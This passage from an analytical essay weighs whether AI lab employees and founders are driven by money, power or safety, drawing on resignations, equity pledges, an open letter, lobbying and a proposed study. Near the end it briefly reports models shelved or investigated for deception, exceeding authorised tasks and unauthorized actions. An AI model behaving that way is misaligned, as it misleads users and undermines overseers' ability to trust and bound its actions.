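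Self-selection affects every comparison between lab staff and other people. In surveys, Schneider and colleagues found that people with less aversion to acting immorally were more willing to work in industries that others consider immoral. If that also happens in AI, capabilities researchers may have differed from their critics before they were paid anything. They wouldn't necessarily be careless, though. In the study's experiment, workers in the harmful jobs reduced the harm more often than workers in the beneficial jobs increased the benefit.

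Pay data are also hard to get, because usually only the company and the employee know what the employee owns and when it vests. Cheng and colleagues could use public property records, but no such records exist for an engineer's unvested shares. Investigators can often find out from online profiles when someone changed jobs, but the vesting test also requires knowing when that person's shares vest.

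Employers can also influence the answers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), so a few details about someone's job and joining date could identify them in a supposedly anonymous survey. People may also change their answers if they guess what a study is about. Jha and Shayo avoided this by sending their political and financial questions in separate surveys from anonymous sources. When they asked participants what the researchers could learn from the investment study, only one mentioned the election.

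### A study that could combine the tests

A university team could follow technical applicants to several frontier labs for five years, including applicants who turned down an offer. It would not need the labs' permission for most of the work:

1. Before anyone starts a job, the team asks applicants how dangerous they think AI is, how careful they consider each lab, and which of several detailed slowdown rules they would support.
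2. Those who join a lab give the team the size and vesting dates of their share grants. The team stores this information separately from their names.
3. Every six months, participants answer the questions about AI again and make forecasts for prizes. The questions about money come in a separate survey. Both continue after people leave.
4. The team compares people hired just before and just after a jump in share price, and tracks resignations around each person's vesting dates.
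5. If a lab agrees to help, it offers a random selection of capabilities researchers a year of safety research with the same pay, shares and computing power.

The team would publish its predictions before collecting data, so that nobody could choose a motive to fit the results. If worried staff resigned in unusual numbers after their equity vested, that would suggest they had stayed for the money. If people's opinions of rival labs worsened after they joined a lab, and worsened most among those who happened to receive the most valuable grants, self-interest would probably be shaping their beliefs. Researchers who supported a costly slowdown and accepted the safety job would fit the safer-hands explanation best.

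The number of people would limit the study more than the amount of wealth. Compton reports that Anthropic's employees held a combined $232 billion in shares when the company listed, an average of about $44 million each. But suppose 2% of staff normally resign in a quarter and vesting doubles that rate. Among 1,000 people, resignations would rise from 20 to 40, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Among 100 worried capabilities researchers, they would rise from two to four, which could easily happen by chance. The team would probably have to combine results from several labs and years.

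People who are at a lab only for the money might also be the least willing to take part in the study. The study would also reveal little about founders, because there are too few of them to compare statistically. The best evidence about them will usually be private documents and individual decisions in which they gave up something they valued.

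## What researchers' choices have shown so far

Nobody has run such a study, so the evidence comes from resignations, pledges, petitions and company decisions, most of them since 2024. A decision by Anthropic or OpenAI is evidence about the few people who run the company, but it shows little about why an ordinary engineer works there.

### Coxon and Kokotajlo

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is good evidence that he wasn't at Anthropic mainly for the money. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested in November. Nolan reports that Anthropic was then aiming for a stock market listing as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion.

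Thompson writes that Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, which fits the safer-hands argument. Coxon later stopped believing that a careful company could stay careful in a race. He told Mills that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought could help people justify pushing ahead. This supports the idea that self-interest can shape belief. Zarkesh made a similar complaint in November, but the two accounts may not be independent, since Zarkesh had probably read about Coxon's.

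A skeptic can point out that Coxon could afford to leave because he still had shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own listing at a reported value of more than $1 trillion. He also gained an audience. His resignation post drew over 115 million views, and on the day Anthropic listed, he spoke to a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters. But he could hardly have expected that much attention, and he also criticized OpenAI, which did not help the value of his shares.

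Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit by mid-April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which barred criticism of OpenAI, and so risked losing his vested equity, about 85% of his family's net worth. Others had little time to weigh the same choice. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's finding that in two cases the exit papers expired after seven days.

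Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end because OpenAI dropped the threat after Piper's reporting. But when he refused, he had good reason to think he might lose almost everything, and that expectation is what matters in judging his motives.

His refusal is stronger evidence against greed than Coxon's resignation, because he risked wealth he had already earned. But he had already decided to leave, so he took that risk to be free to speak. An equally unselfish person might have signed and given the money away, and some people asked afterward whether that would have done more good. Former colleagues who signed weren't necessarily greedier than he was.

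### Other departures

Many of Kokotajlo's colleagues also left OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months. Two of the most senior, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left on the same day in May 2024. This is one former employee's estimate, but if it is roughly right, access to a lab's models was not enough to keep many safety researchers there.

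Leike left OpenAI but stayed in the field, and had joined Anthropic by the time he signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in 2026. Someone who believes the safer-hands argument should be willing to help a more careful rival, so his move is consistent with that belief. Ordinary career motives could also explain it, since Anthropic could offer him similar work, good colleagues and shares that later became very valuable.

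Most of the people who have publicly quit over safety concerns were not doing capabilities research. Kokotajlo worked on governance, while Leike, Benton and Sharma worked on safety. Coxon and Zarkesh are the clearest exceptions. Capabilities researchers may worry less or have more to lose. But safety researchers also have more reason to explain their departures publicly, and the press doesn't cover a capabilities researcher who quietly moves to a university.

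Zarkesh's departure is weaker evidence against the money explanation than Coxon's. He had been at Anthropic for almost two years, far longer than the six-month minimum, so he presumably left with valuable shares. But he published his criticism a week after the listing, when he probably still owned some of the shares.

Mills writes that several researchers have also left Google over safety, but after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". They may have stayed for the money, or they may have slowly lost faith in their employer. Google's shares have long been publicly traded, so these researchers could sell theirs as they vested, without waiting for the company to go public. By leaving, they would mainly have given up future pay.

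Comparable retention figures for the labs are scarce. Zarkesh writes that "not many people leave Anthropic", which is plausible, but a rising share price, interesting work or a belief that Anthropic is the safest lab could each explain it. The departures from OpenAI in 2024 are more informative because they were concentrated among safety staff. Money alone would not explain why those staff in particular left a company whose value was rising.

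### Pledges by Anthropic's founders

In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven founders were pledging to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes had estimated that each was worth about $3.7 billion. The Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion, based on the price Anthropic set for its listing. That implies combined holdings of about $140 billion, or $20 billion each if the founders own equal amounts. After giving away 80%, each would still have $4 billion, slightly more than their total estimated wealth in January.

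Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided the timing, amounts or recipients. The founders also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

If the founders keep their promise, that will be good evidence that they aren't building AI mainly to become as rich as possible. The promise alone is weak evidence, because they have given up very little so far. The historian Benjamin Soskis said few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The founders would be embarrassed to break such a public promise, but they could more easily explain delaying it for decades.

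Even a completed donation would not be strong evidence that the founders don't want power, because whoever decides how to distribute $16 billion has great influence over charities, universities and perhaps AI policy. How much the donation shows about their motives will depend on who receives the money and whether the founders hand the decisions to someone else.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, two of Anthropic's early investors, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. They fund AI safety work but don't build AI, so their choice isn't evidence of researchers' motives. It does show that a large shareholder could give up personal profit before the company went public.

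### Pledges by Anthropic's staff

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its share donation program, Canelakes reports. The company matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and pledges from newer employees one to one. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching gifts. If those estimates are right, roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock came from longer-serving employees.

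Pledges this large are hard to explain if everyone at Anthropic wants only money. They equal about a tenth of the $232 billion in shares that employees reportedly held when the company listed. If half of the 5,300 employees pledged, the average pledge was worth nearly $9 million.

The match lowers the cost of giving, so many donors may be only moderately unselfish. An employee who pledges $100,000 of shares under the three-to-one match sends $400,000 to charity. The pledge is worthwhile for anyone who values a dollar for charity at more than 25 cents of their own money. The threshold is 50 cents under the one-to-one match and a dollar without a match.

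The three-to-one match also gives unselfish employees a stronger interest in the share price. If a pledged share rises by $10, charities gain $40. A researcher who keeps none of the money could still hesitate to recommend a delay that would take billions of dollars from charities fighting disease.

Staff pledges are probably more binding than the founders'. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds. Employees who transfer shares to these funds can recommend grants but can't take the money back. The money may still take years to reach a working charity, because the funds have no minimum annual payout.

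Founders and staff appear to have given little in the first days after the listing. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at least one founder would soon donate to a government savings program for children. AsiaOne reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The lack of large gifts so far isn't evidence of bad faith, since this lock-up would delay sincere and insincere donors equally.

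### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of several frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On the first day, 1,134 had signed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter's page, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171, and Nolan later reported more than 1,300.

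Several signatories direct work on making AI more capable, which makes it harder to argue that only safety staff are worried. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, they included Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. They signed a statement that AI progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

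According to the letter, there has been no slowdown because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. This is the explanation one would expect from people who race only because their rivals do.

Signing an open letter requires little sacrifice, and Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed this one, so their staff were agreeing with their employers. The signatures are therefore evidence that these researchers see some danger, but they barely help to show whether the researchers keep building AI for the money or because they think it is safer in their hands than in others'.

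Signatories' personal comments give more detail about individual motives. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. He concluded that people had to coordinate to slow it down, which goes well beyond developing tools for possible use. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Only 76 signatories left comments, and they were probably among the most committed.

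Most lab employees didn't sign the letter. Even if all 1,171 people listed on its page had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up less than a quarter of the company's November workforce. Some of those who didn't sign may have doubted the danger, disliked the proposal, worried about their jobs or never read the letter.

### The lab leaders' conditional support

The heads of the labs have publicly gone further than the letter. Thompson credits Amodei with repeatedly urging a "global pause" and notes that Altman supports plans to slow down. Amodei's own proposal is narrower, and he opposed a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November follow-up to the September essay, he asked for laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

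OpenAI's leaders prefer a limit based on how well a model predicts text. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Altman called Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Both leaders support limits only if the limits also bind their competitors. A leader who races only out of fear of rivals would take this position, but so would one who wants credit for caution and expects no such law to pass. Even if it passed, the law might not hurt the leading company. If a rival is 60 days behind and each company has to wait 75 days after reaching the same level, the leading company resumes first and keeps its 60-day lead.

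A leader's support for a limit would be more revealing if the limit clearly made the company lose its lead, or if the leader kept supporting it after learning that a rival's preferred version was more likely to pass. Neither Altman nor Amodei has faced such a choice yet.

### Brockman's donations and his employees' protest

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Brockman was withdrawing his support after an intense backlash.

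Brockman's $50 million pledge is less than 0.2% of his OpenAI stake, which is worth close to $30 billion, so if he wanted to protect that fortune, he could regard the pledge as a cheap investment. It also fits a sincere belief that strict rules would do more harm than good. It is much harder to reconcile with the idea that he keeps building AI only because nobody will impose a binding slowdown, since someone in that position should want more candidates who would impose one.

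The decision by OpenAI's president to back down reveals more about his staff than about him. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the politics behind it. Employees who oppose a campaign against regulation seem to care about more than the value of their shares. They may also have wanted to protect OpenAI's reputation before its stock market listing, or have objected to the campaign group's politics. Whatever their motives, they changed a founder's decision without resigning, which supports the claim that people can sometimes do good by staying.

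### The November debates over unreleased models

By November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether the public should ever have access to their strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

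By these accounts, disbelief in the danger explains less of why OpenAI's researchers keep building than Coxon's description suggested in September. Either he was too harsh or opinions changed that fall, after further security incidents and rapid progress. However, Mills's sources were probably more worried than their colleagues, because people who see no problem have little reason to contact a reporter.

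Employees hoping to raise the share price would be unlikely to tell a reporter that their company couldn't control its products or should stop making new ones, so the story probably isn't advertising, even though a model too powerful to release sounds impressive. Many of the employees in the story also said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and some thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's impression that senior staff are the most concerned, but executives could be very frightened and still look complacent to employees who see them approve the next model.

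Employees of AI companies who argue for stopping training give much better evidence that they put safety first than those who argue for keeping the strongest models inside the company. Keeping the models inside would give up some sales, but it would also leave a few people in control of technology that nobody else could use, so someone who wanted power could support it. Stopping training would give up sales, power and the pleasure of discovery. It is unknown how many employees argue for stopping.

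### Anthropic's delays and its dropped commitment

Anthropic has made some decisions that slowed its own progress. A spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security, and that it might hold back again "even when it costs us". Zarkesh adds that the company moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. He had little reason to flatter Anthropic, since by then he had left and become a critic.

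These choices make it less likely that Anthropic's leaders care only about speed and profit. How much less likely depends on details the company hasn't published, especially how long the delay lasted and how many people moved. A company that wanted only to protect its value might have done the same, because better security also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, and a serious accident just before the listing could have cost shareholders far more than a short delay.

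The reassignments resemble the proposed test of offering capabilities researchers a safety job at equal pay, but Zarkesh doesn't say whether the researchers volunteered or their managers told them to move. If many volunteered, that would count against the idea that they stay mainly to build larger models. If managers ordered the moves, they would be evidence about the managers' choices instead.

Anthropic also removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also thinks Anthropic's safety policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's chatbots.

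Either a profit motive or the safer-hands argument would explain the removal, because an executive who wanted profit would dislike a promise to stop while competitors continued, and so would one who thought those competitors were reckless. The decision does count against the idea that Anthropic's leaders would accept losing the race to keep a promise. The later delay shows that they can still slow down without a commitment, but outsiders now have to rely more on their judgment when stopping would hurt the company most.

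Shortly before the listing, the Center for AI Safety joined a public statement objecting that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) also accuses Anthropic of trying to consolidate power. Racing is consistent with that motive, but the earlier calculation showed that a founder who only fears a rival's power will also race.

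### OpenAI's shelved model

Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

Shelving a finished model is costly, so the decision makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's leaders ignore safety whenever money is at stake. But customers don't want an AI agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI could have made the same decision for commercial reasons. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It would be better evidence if OpenAI withheld a model that worked well for customers, and did so only because the model endangered everyone else.

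A company can also cancel a release and keep building more powerful AI. Nolan reports that both labs took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models, yet OpenAI started training a stronger model on August 28. OpenAI has since adopted safety requirements that it says could slow its releases. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson said of that company's own models.

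### Anthropic's draft bill and charitable fund

Anthropic's lobbying gives some support to the suspicion that AI companies want favorable regulation. In October 2026, someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that the company had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it would be better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so many state laws. A single federal law would be simpler for Anthropic to follow and might spare it stricter rules in some states.

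Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said Amodei's ideas about pacing AI were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply and objects that a company's opening proposal tends to set the terms of later negotiation, so leaving out its strongest ideas makes them less likely to become law.

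Anthropic has also spent money to support regulation, giving $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. The donation is some evidence that the company really supports rules, although the group could also help Anthropic get the kind of rules it prefers.

Anthropic's largest gift was 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, to the Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes reports that the shares were worth about $74 billion on November 23. The gift diluted every other shareholder, including the founders and staff. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg also treats the company's charitable commitments as a cost to investors. Leaders who cared only about profit would need to expect a large benefit in return.

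The fund may improve Anthropic's reputation. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) points out that Anthropic announced it a month before the company's listing, when public reactions to AI were becoming more negative. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and has not announced a timetable for its grants. The $500,000 that the company gave to a food bank and other San Francisco Bay Area groups in November came from a separate $50 million commitment.
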